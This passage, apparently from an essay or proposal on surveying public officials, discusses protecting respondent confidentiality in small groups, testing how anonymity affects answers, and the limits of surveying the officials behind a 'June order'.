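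Published results also need to protect small groups. A common rule is to publish nothing about groups of fewer than ten people, but if all ten members of a committee gave the same answer, readers can tell what each of them thinks. Some members will still doubt that their answers are confidential. To measure how much this affects responses, researchers could give a random half of the sample a fully anonymous form, though they couldn't match those answers to voting records. With 50 people in each half, the test would detect only gaps of about 20 points or more, so detecting smaller ones would require several survey waves or the inclusion of state legislators.

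There may be no safe way to survey officials such as those behind the June order. Any useful breakdown of ten people's answers would identify them, and a leak could affect negotiations with companies or foreign governments. Former officials can speak more freely about how such decisions are made, but they can only guess what their successors would do.
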